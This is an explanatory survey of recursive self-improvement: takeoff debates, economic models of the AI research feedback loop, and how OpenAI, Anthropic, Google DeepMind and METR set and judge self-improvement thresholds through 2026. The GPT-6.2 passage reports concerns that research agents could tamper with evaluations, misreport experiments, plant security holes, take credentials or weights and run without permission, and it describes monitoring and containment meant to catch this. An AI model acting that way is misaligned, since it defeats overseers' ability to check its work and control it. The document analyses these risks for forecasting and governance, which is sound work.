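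Chollet therefore saw civilization as the system that improves itself, as it has for thousands of years. He thought that scientific progress had stayed roughly linear even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially. If no individual human can design a greater intelligence, he saw little reason to expect a single AI to do it.

Yudkowsky published a reply within weeks. He argued that the brain must matter a great deal too, because chimpanzees raised among humans still don't learn physics. He also thought the history of civilization was a poor guide, because people had never improved the brains they invented with. In the terms of his 2002 paper, civilization has been only a weakly self-improving process.

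Chollet's argument is most convincing against the idea of an isolated program that becomes superintelligent by thinking about its own code, because such a program would have few ways to discover new facts. The argument is less convincing against an AI with access to the Internet, laboratories and a million copies of itself, because that AI would have both the surroundings and the culture that he considers necessary. It would also have to share them with other AIs and with people, as in Hanson's world of many projects.

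### How a takeoff can be fast without a loop

Whether a loop drives a takeoff does not determine how fast the takeoff is. The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942 and described in Yudkowsky's 2013 report, illustrates the difference. When Enrico Fermi let the reaction sustain itself, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the level of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, by the decay of fission products. If the other neutrons alone had produced the same 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same gain per round can thus produce growth a thousand times as fast if the rounds are shorter.

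A takeoff can also be fast without any self-improvement. Suppose that developers have every part of a human-level AI researcher except one, and that computers keep getting cheaper while they look for it. When they find it, the world's computers might be able to run ten million copies of the researcher, so artificial researchers would outnumber human ones almost immediately. Bostrom calls the unused capacity a hardware overhang. In his equation, people supply all the optimisation power in this case, and recalcitrance is briefly very low.

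Evidence that self-improvement is weak doesn't rule out a sudden takeoff, because other routes to one are possible. Developers could train a much larger model and find that it has crossed some threshold of ability, as the human brain did without redesigning itself.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, expected an intelligence explosion but a slow takeoff. His *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with an actual rate of around 3%. Even a slow takeoff would therefore bring the fastest growth in history, and the whole transition could fit into the months or years that Bostrom called a moderate takeoff.

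Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date can still meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. In the p = 2 case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If output doubles in sixteen years, then eight, four, two and one, the four-year doubling is complete before the one-year doubling begins. Modeled output then reaches infinity a year after the one-year doubling ends.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because technologies usually work badly before they work well. Before any AI is excellent at AI research, another will be mediocre at it, and developers will already be using that one wherever it is useful. If the gain of the loop climbs gradually from 0.5 to 0.9 and then 0.99, it multiplies the researchers' work by 2, then 10, then 100 before the loop can sustain itself, so people would see large effects years before the explosion.

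This depends on the gain rising slowly compared with the length of a round. At a gain of 0.99, it takes about 300 rounds for the total to approach a hundred times the original work. If each round takes months, the gain could pass 1 long before most of that effect appears. A single new architecture might also raise the gain from 0.5 to 1.5 at once. Yudkowsky thought such jumps were likely, citing the difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to produce technology, whereas AI companies are competing to find every profitable improvement, which leaves fewer large ones to stumble on later.

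## Models of AI research as a feedback loop, 2015–2026

The AI systems that help with AI research mostly write code and run experiments for the next model, rather than rewriting themselves. They work alongside people in companies with limited money and chips. Economists already modeled this kind of process by treating research as an industry that turns workers' effort into better technology. From 2015 onwards, economists and others adapted these models to AI, so that AI systems do the research and the technology they improve supplies more workers. The models represent how quickly improvements get harder to find, which Good had left open, as a number people can try to estimate.

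### Nordhaus's tests and the last tasks to automate

In 2015 the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* whether cheaper computing could make economic growth accelerate without limit. His answer depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1 and computing gets cheaper, buyers use so much more of it that its share of spending rises, and the whole economy eventually grows at the pace of computing. If it is below 1, the share falls, and growth depends more and more on whatever has not become cheap. This happened with farming, which shrank to a few percent of rich economies as machines and fertilizer made food far cheaper.

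In an economy on the first path, productivity growth should be speeding up, for example, and information technology should make up a growing share of all capital. Nordhaus tested several such predictions on American data. A few of the results pointed towards a singularity but most did not, and he concluded that it was not near. But his tests cover the economy as a whole, so they could easily miss a feedback loop inside a few AI companies.

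Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to individual tasks in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, machines do some of the tasks in production or research and people do the rest. If the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the slowest ones limit total output, however good machines get at the others. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year can then produce steady exponential growth rather than an explosion. If machines take over every research task, growth can become infinite in finite time unless ideas get harder to find too quickly, because new ideas raise output, output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas.

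### The research production function

Most models of the AI loop start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above 0 makes the percentage growth rate of A fall over time. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to steady growth in the number of researchers.

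To apply the equation to AI, let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If AI systems do all the research, L is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). This growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Solomonoff made the same substitution for hardware in 1985.

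The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. Ignoring duplicated work, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If λ is 1, then β is 1/r, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). Suppose the first doubling takes six months.

- If r = 1.2, each later doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. The lengths add up to about 4.6 years, at which point A becomes infinite.
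- If r = 1, every doubling takes six months, and growth is exponential.
- If r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before, and growth is slower than exponential.

Duplicated work changes the timing but not the threshold. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, each doubling is only about 6% shorter than the last, and the whole series of doublings takes about 8.9 years.

Ord points out that this is really a model of an efficiency explosion, because the automated researchers become more numerous without becoming cleverer. He thinks it may give a lower bound, since a company could also assign its automated researchers to making cleverer ones. But the model may overestimate the value of having more researchers. Tadepalli (2026) observes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that it implies some large enough group of first-year computer science students would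 do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Technology could also advance very quickly without r being above 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same equation to research in general. Using a conservative estimate of how fast research effort would grow in the decade after AI research effort matches the human total, it calculates that technology would advance by more than 300 years of ordinary progress in those ten years. The calculation assumes this growth in research effort, which doesn't have to come from the loop.

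### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r without observing a fully automated laboratory. If software efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that algorithms have become three times as efficient every year, so that developers need a third as much computing power to reach the same capability a year later. The staff of leading AI companies and the computing power for their experiments have also roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1.

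Other researchers have used different data. Forethought reports an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI and another by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who adjusted the figures for kinds of AI progress other than efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Daniel Eth and Davidson used the same parameter in 2025 to ask what would happen once AI did all the research.

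| Estimate | Data | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Efficiency gains in several areas of AI | Varies by area | 0.8 to 3.5 across areas |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Efficiency gains, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Past progress in three subfields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | Wide |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Growth of efficiency, staff and experiments | About 1 | Not given |
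| Tadepalli | Efficiency gains on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Davidson and Houlden's range for r and Tadepalli's both extend well below and well above 1, allowing either a slowdown or an acceleration. Much of the uncertainty is about how fast software efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5 times a year, for training small models, to ten times a year, for all software improvements together. With research input tripling each year, the lower figure would make r about 0.4 and the higher one about 2.1.

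Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. But how long this takes depends heavily on r and on the starting pace. In the simple model above, with a first doubling of six months, a tenfold speedup takes 1.6 years if r is 1.9 and 4.1 years if r is 1.2.

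These estimates also describe a period when staff and computing power grew together. In a software explosion, automated labour would grow very quickly while the number of chips stayed about the same, so the past returns might not hold.

### Three loops and three explosions

AI could also improve the supply of chips, which would matter most if the returns to software turned out to be too low. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops:

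- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the ways people use a finished model. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months.
- In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same factories produce better chips. Making as many new chips as already exist might take about a year.
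- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials. New factories take years.

In the Forethought paper, Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill expect AI to take over these kinds of work in roughly that order, with the earlier loops still running when the later ones begin. This gives three possible explosions. For each, they estimate the chance that it would accelerate once AI did the work, assuming regulation or conflict did not stop it, and how much computing it could add before reaching physical limits. The last column shows effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it.

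| Explosion | Loops | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | About 75% | About 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | All three | About 90% | About 10²³ times, using energy captured on Earth |

The chances rise partly because each past doubling of hardware research inputs produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, although those inputs included more than cognitive work. The argument about chip production relies little on historical data. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, so any improvement in their design raises the returns above 1, as long as raw materials don't become too hard to extract.

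The estimates of room for growth are much more speculative. For software, Forethought assumes that the first AI at the level of top human experts would take about 10²⁹ calculations to train, compared with perhaps 10²⁴ for a person's lifetime of learning. Closing that gap would make software 100,000 times as efficient. Forethought guesses that software could then surpass the brain's efficiency by another factor of ten million, for a total gain of 10¹². In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so software alone might provide four more such jumps.

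An explosion could still happen after the software loop slows down. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software quickly improves a thousandfold and then slows, and years later the hardware loops take over. A software explosion and a full-stack explosion would also put different people in control. One company with enough chips might carry out a software explosion by itself, but a full-stack explosion would need factories, mines and power plants in many countries.

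### When experiments need more computing power

In the simplest model, automated researchers need only the chips they run on. Real AI research also requires chips for many experiments. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. If millions of automated researchers had to share a fixed number of chips for their experiments, many might spend most of their time waiting.

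In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) analyse this problem using the elasticity of substitution, this time between research labour and computing power.

- If the elasticity is above 1, more thought can make up for fewer experiments, and a software explosion requires only that r is above 1, as before.
- If it is exactly 1, labour counts in proportion to its weight in research. With a weight of one half, r would have to be above 2.
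- If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling when the amount of computing power is fixed, however many automated researchers there are. An explosion is then possible only if software progress makes further progress so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could cause one too.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity in two ways from data on leading AI companies. It came out above 1 when they counted computing power directly, but below 1 when they measured computing power relative to the size of the leading models. The results differ because those models keep growing. If a company gets ten times as much computing power, but its largest model also takes ten times as much to train, the first measure rises tenfold while the second stays the same, because the company can't run any more full-scale experiments than before.

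Which measure is better depends on how well small experiments predict the behavior of large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve these predictions. But some methods that work on a small model may fail on a large one, and nobody has published the data needed to tell how often this happens.

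Training compute could be a separate limit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress had mostly benefited large models, so some improvements may be worth little until training runs get larger. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until T grows. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less discouraging explanation for Gundlach's finding, that researchers may have looked for methods suited to large models because they expected computing power to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might look for different methods.

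### Which tasks AI can do, and how cheaply

Tadepalli models only how AI replaces human thought, leaving out the computing power used for experiments and training. The model divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much of that work each chip can do. Each has its own returns to research, and both returns must be above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

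The tasks that only people can do limit how much efficiency gains alone can speed up research. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, as Tadepalli assumes, unlimited AI labour makes research only about six times as productive when AI can do half of the tasks. When AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times, because people can concentrate on the remaining 10% and extra work on the other tasks can partly make up for the limited work on those. Capability gains alone are not enough either, because the same chips have to be spread over more and more tasks.

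Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability from the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every four to seven months. Combined with an assumption about how many research tasks there are of each length, this trend gives returns of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The returns to efficiency are 1.07, and they were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

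A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations. This is close to Forethought's estimate for software, but Tadepalli doesn't assume that AI ever does all the research. AI only has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and a shrinking fraction can always be left to humans. The 49% also reflects great uncertainty about efficiency progress. Acceleration occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

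### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. In their model, more efficient software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the software. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in software efficiency is

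r × (research effort from capability) × (capability from efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Judging by past models, each doubling of software efficiency seems to add about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, so each point must increase research effort by about 15%.

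The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clearly measurable help. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, which makes the product in the condition about 0.56. For the product to reach 1, research effort would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

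That average could hide a recent change. If the first eight points had raised researchers' productivity by only 15% and the last eight had then multiplied it by 3.5, the total gain would still be about fourfold, but the recent return would already be just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns are increasing. They also lack data on how companies divide their research spending, so r could be far from 1.

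Even if the condition were met, an acceleration might be brief, because AI may improve some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose that two steps each use half of the computing power, and AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one of them. Efficiency nearly doubles, then stops improving until AI can help with the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. AI might also improve rapidly at writing code and solving mathematical problems, where a computer can check the answers, without improving as much at work that matters to the rest of the economy.

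Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and Forethought sets no exact threshold for the term. If AI sped up progress twentyfold and the pace then stayed constant, Chan and colleagues would call that an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues wouldn't even count it as self-sustaining acceleration.

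### The effect of delay

The equation behind r assumes that better software starts to help with research as soon as someone discovers it. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the seventh doubling takes only three months, about as long as developers need to train a new leading model. After that, the equation implies that efficiency doubles more than once per training run.

Ord argues that this is where models based on economics make singular growth look too easy. If the same example moves in three-month rounds, and the software at the start of each round determines that round's progress, efficiency never becomes infinite. It is only about 3,800 times its starting value when the continuous version becomes infinite.

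Even without delay, a strong loop can avoid reaching infinity in finite time if growth is proportional to A·log(A). This would happen if automated researchers learned a little from one another's work, making each one's productivity proportional to the logarithm of their total number. Ord thinks such growth is unusual in continuous models but much more common with delay.

Eth and Davidson considered a way to avoid the delay, in which AI makes each training run faster than the last, but Ord expects training time to reach some minimum. He also warns against using the doubling time in place of the generation time. The doubling time can shrink towards zero because each round brings a larger improvement, even if the rounds don't get any shorter.

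Ord suggests one plausible course for an intelligence explosion. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth speeds up. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, if each round still multiplies capability by the same factor. Finally, growth levels off. The limit might come from the available data or the kind of hardware in use, so an explosion could end well short of the greatest possible intelligence.

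*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes delay in its equations from the start. Its measure of the loop's gain is a reproduction number, like the one used to describe the spread of a disease. This number is the amount an improvement adds to later research productivity, multiplied by the fraction of that increase that reaches the next system, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder.

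Hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up research without necessarily changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Beyond a certain point, more research effort also can't make the amplification faster. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a small improvement can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 per cycle, or 2.25 per year.

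In Burtsev's model, progress gets steadily harder within any one approach to AI, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. Even a short period above 1 can bring superintelligence much sooner. Without any feedback, his example reaches human-level AI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. In one scenario, the reproduction number rises only a little above 1 and falls back before AI reaches the human level, yet superintelligence arrives after about 25 years. In the scenario with the strongest feedback, human-level AI and superintelligence arrive within six months of each other. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as forecasts.

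He also shows that several laboratories can sustain a loop together when none could do so alone. Suppose each of two laboratories gets 0.7 units of further improvement from every unit of its own improvement and 0.4 from every unit of the other's. Either laboratory's gains would fade if it worked alone. If both improve by one unit, each gets 1.1 units of further improvement. A regulator who measured the loop inside each laboratory separately would miss the loop between them.

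### Which assumptions cause the disagreement

Forethought's 50% chance of a software acceleration applies after full automation, while the calculation that the loop is still too weak applies to the present, so the two are consistent. If AI does all the research and its labour is proportional to software efficiency, the last two factors in Cunningham and colleagues' condition multiply to 1, and only r matters. Automation could therefore raise the product from about 0.56 to r, even if ideas got no easier to find. Whether that would be enough for an acceleration depends on which estimate of r is right.

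Whether thought can replace computing power in experiments could matter more than the exact value of r. If it can't, even an r of 1.9 would not produce a software explosion with a fixed number of chips. Any lasting acceleration would then depend on the hardware loops, which have much longer delays.

A better estimate of r would also not settle whether growth can reach infinity at a definite date. In Tadepalli's model, growth that sustains its own acceleration always does so, because the exponents are constant and there is no delay. In Ord's model, growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity at a definite date, because each round of the loop has a minimum length. Choosing between these results requires knowing how short a development cycle can become.

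The models also differ on how long an acceleration lasts. If r stayed at 1.2, AI progress would be a hundred times as fast as at the start by the time software had improved by the full 12 factors of ten that Forethought thinks possible. If r fell below 1 after three factors of ten, progress would peak at only about three times its starting pace.

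## What laboratories and evaluators now call recursive self-improvement, 2023–2026

Recursive self-improvement became a practical matter for AI companies when they had to write rules about it. From 2023, the leading developers published safety frameworks, in which they listed dangerous capabilities and promised certain safeguards once a model had them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all included automated AI research among these capabilities, but they set different thresholds for it, somewhere between a useful coding assistant and a machine that builds its own successor.

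### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

A threshold can be a level of ability, such as doing the work of a junior researcher, or a rate of progress, such as two years of progress in one year. All three companies have used both kinds.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, placed AI research under "model autonomy", along with a model's ability to survive and copy itself outside the company's control. A model counted as High if, working in a production codebase, it could carry out open-ended machine learning tasks that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. It counted as Critical if it could do AI research entirely on its own, for example by finding and confirming a way to double compute efficiency.

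In April 2025 the company gave the subject its own category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI self-improvement as one of three tracked categories, beside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. High capability in any of them could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a system. Critical capability could open up unprecedented new routes to harm, and requires safeguards during development as well. For self-improvement, the 2025 framework defines the two levels like this:

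- *High*: the model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024.
- *Critical*: the model can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough. One is an agent that outdoes human research scientists. The other is a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's model o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.

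The second sign of Critical capability measures the speed of research, whereas the description above it refers to full automation. If good assistants made people five times as fast, a laboratory could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time without automating all of its research. OpenAI may have chosen this sign because speed is easy to observe.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained only early thoughts on the subject, about a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would massively boost a malicious AI programme if stolen. In October 2024 Anthropic set a threshold that a model could cross either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in effective training compute. Anthropic defined this acceleration as two years of average progress, at the 2018–2024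 pace, within a single year. It estimated the average at about 35-fold a year, so this acceleration would mean roughly a thousandfold increase in one year. In March 2025 it split the two conditions into separate levels, with stricter security for the second.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists another change to the company's threshold for the automation of AI research. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, explains the policy for a general audience in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* She describes the updated threshold as the point where Anthropic's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, so the threshold is defined by the rate of progress.

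By February 2026 it had become hard to check whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's models scored near the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer measure improvements. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Such a survey can reveal a lot about whether staff find a model useful, but 16 people is a small sample for a claim about catastrophic risk.

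Google DeepMind first set two thresholds in May 2024, a lower one for accelerating AI research and a higher one for automating it. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by making algorithms improve three times as fast. It would cross the higher one if it could automate the whole process of AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour, which the company thought might enable hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities. The company probably meant very fast growth, not growth that becomes infinite. The September 2025 version dropped the references to hyperbolic growth and the factor of three. Its acceleration threshold requires that developers have already used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than it was historically, but it doesn't define "substantially" with a number.

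| Framework | Threshold | Ability or rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025, High | A mid-career research engineer to assist every researcher | Ability |
| OpenAI, 2025, Critical | An agent better than human research scientists, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Either |
| Anthropic, 2024 | An entry-level remote researcher, or two years of progress in one | Either |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Two years of progress in one | Rate |
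| Google DeepMind, 2025, acceleration | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Rate |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, automation | The work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Ability |

The companies can test a model's ability before they put it to work, but they can measure the rate of research progress only after using the model for some months, when the faster research has already happened. They also have to choose a baseline period and work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. However, the rate is closer to what people fear, because a model could pass every test of research ability and still speed up a laboratory very little if its experiments had to wait for chips.

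The numbers aren't comparable between companies. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, while OpenAI's rate for Critical capability is five times the pace of 2024. A laboratory that worked three times as fast as before would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) accompanied two new models, Astra and Sol, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI determined that Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol did not. Astra was the "first externally released model" to receive this rating, wording that leaves open whether an internal model had reached High earlier. Astra was also rated Critical in a separate category, cybersecurity.

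The AI blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests behind the self-improvement rating. They asked a model to:

- find out from the code and logs why an OpenAI research experiment had failed;
- write a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation, so that it ran faster on an OpenAI chip than a reference version and gave the same output;
- reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy;
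- improve an already trained model at a particular task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power;
- train a model on data from a machine learning competition, and compare its predictions with reference solutions.

In each of these tests, someone else has chosen the problem and defined success. Research engineers often work this way, so the tests suit the High threshold. They give little evidence about whether a model could decide what is worth investigating, which an agent better than human research scientists would have to do.

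thezvi thinks the tests don't give a great picture alone, but are good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company. He also notices that on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Astra and Sol are very close together. Only one of them reached High, so a general capability score seems to be a poor guide to which side of this threshold a model is on.

OpenAI warns that a model that does research could change the code or results of evaluations, generate unsuitable training data, put security holes in research software, or give people misleading accounts of its experiments. Such work might look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but if it got past automatic checks and human reviewers, it could weaken the safety measures of later models. OpenAI also worries that research agents could get hold of passwords or model weights and run without permission.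 Both dangers exist even if the loop's gain is tiny, because a laboratory can depend on AI for its research without progressing any faster.

OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour (actions the developers did not intend) and strengthening the containment around internal training and evaluation. These are safeguards for a model rated High. If a model reaches Critical in self-improvement, the company must halt further development under the 2025 framework until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

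### Anthropic's threshold and METR's doubt

In its August report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the point where two years of progress happen in one. It invited METR to check this and gave it 11 weeks inside the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold.

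After reading her colleagues' findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Her comment appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR and Anthropic could disagree about this while looking at the same data because the estimate is so near the threshold that the answer depends on details of the definition. METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

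METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If progress has doubled and 80% of the extra progress came from AI, AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.8, just under the threshold. But AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers during the period METR used for comparison, so the multiple would be larger compared with a laboratory that used no AI.

The baseline period also matters. METR compared recent progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's 2024 wording used the average from 2018 to 2024. If progress was slower in those earlier years, a laboratory could reach twice the old average without being twice as fast as it was last year. Anthropic's threshold also concerned effective training compute, whereas METR relied largely on benchmark scores, which don't convert to effective compute at a fixed rate.

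METR could be right both that the threshold had been crossed and that the risk was low, because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. A crossed threshold is therefore weak evidence of danger by itself, and the warning is useful only if the promised safeguards are ready by then.

### Who uses the broad sense and who uses the strict one

METR's reports are about "AI R&D acceleration", which is a rate. Companies and journalists more often write about "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) and have used the term in both the broad and the strict sense.

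OpenAI alone has used the term in several ways. The Critical threshold of April 2025 equates it with fully automated research. Two months later, in his essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman described people using AI tools to build better AI as a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. He also described loops outside the laboratory, in which the money that AI earns pays for more data centres and robots build other robots. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, treats recursive self-improvement as still to come and raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to systems capable of it.

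In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it claimed had helped to create itself. Staff had used early versions to find faults in the training of later ones. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, discusses OpenAI's claim.

In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he strongly expected the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI). *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) explains his use of the term as AI systems increasingly helping to improve their successors. By that definition RSI had already started, since OpenAI's researchers were using AI to write code and run experiments, but Pachocki evidently had a much stronger version in mind. By the end of the month he and Jack Clark of Anthropic had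 co-written a paper on the subject with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a progress report of 18 November 2026, defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) most broadly, as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". The company added that its reporting didn't mean it intended to pursue "full RSI", where "full" now distinguishes the strict sense from the broad one. OpenAI had admitted in September that it didn't know how to achieve full RSI safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

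Anthropic prefers the strict sense, in which an AI system builds its own successor. It used the term this way in "When AI builds itself", from June 2026, and said that this had not happened. It kept to that definition in September, when it announced that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company did not claim Claude could build its successor independently.

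Journalists differ in which of these meanings they use. Fortune (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI models designing and building the next generation "with little human intervention", which is close to the strict meaning but allows some human involvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* applies the term only to a system that designs and develops its successor without any human intervention. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) uses both meanings, reporting that recursive self-improvement may already be underway, while "true" self-improving systems are close but not yet here.

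### Scales of automation

A scale can avoid some of this trouble by dividing the distance between the two senses into steps. Epoch AI developed one with six levels, from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

- At AL3, AI collaborates. It can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
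- At AL4, AI leads. It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI can identify a problem, decide what work to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without any human involvement.

Anthropic's figure for the work that Claude leads refers to AL4. The company reported no AL5 work anywhere in the research it measured.

The step from AL4 to AL5 is larger than the others because the AI has to find the problem as well as solve it. But even AL5 in every task would not quite be strict recursive self-improvement, because the scale describes only who does the work. A fully autonomous laboratory could produce a successor no better than the last model.

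OpenAI used another framework from Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases: choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. Help Net Security reports that by August 2026 agents were doing more in every phase but still rarely did high-level planning. A breakdown by phase is more informative than a single percentage, because a laboratory can automate most of its work by volume and still depend on people for a small part that determines the rest.

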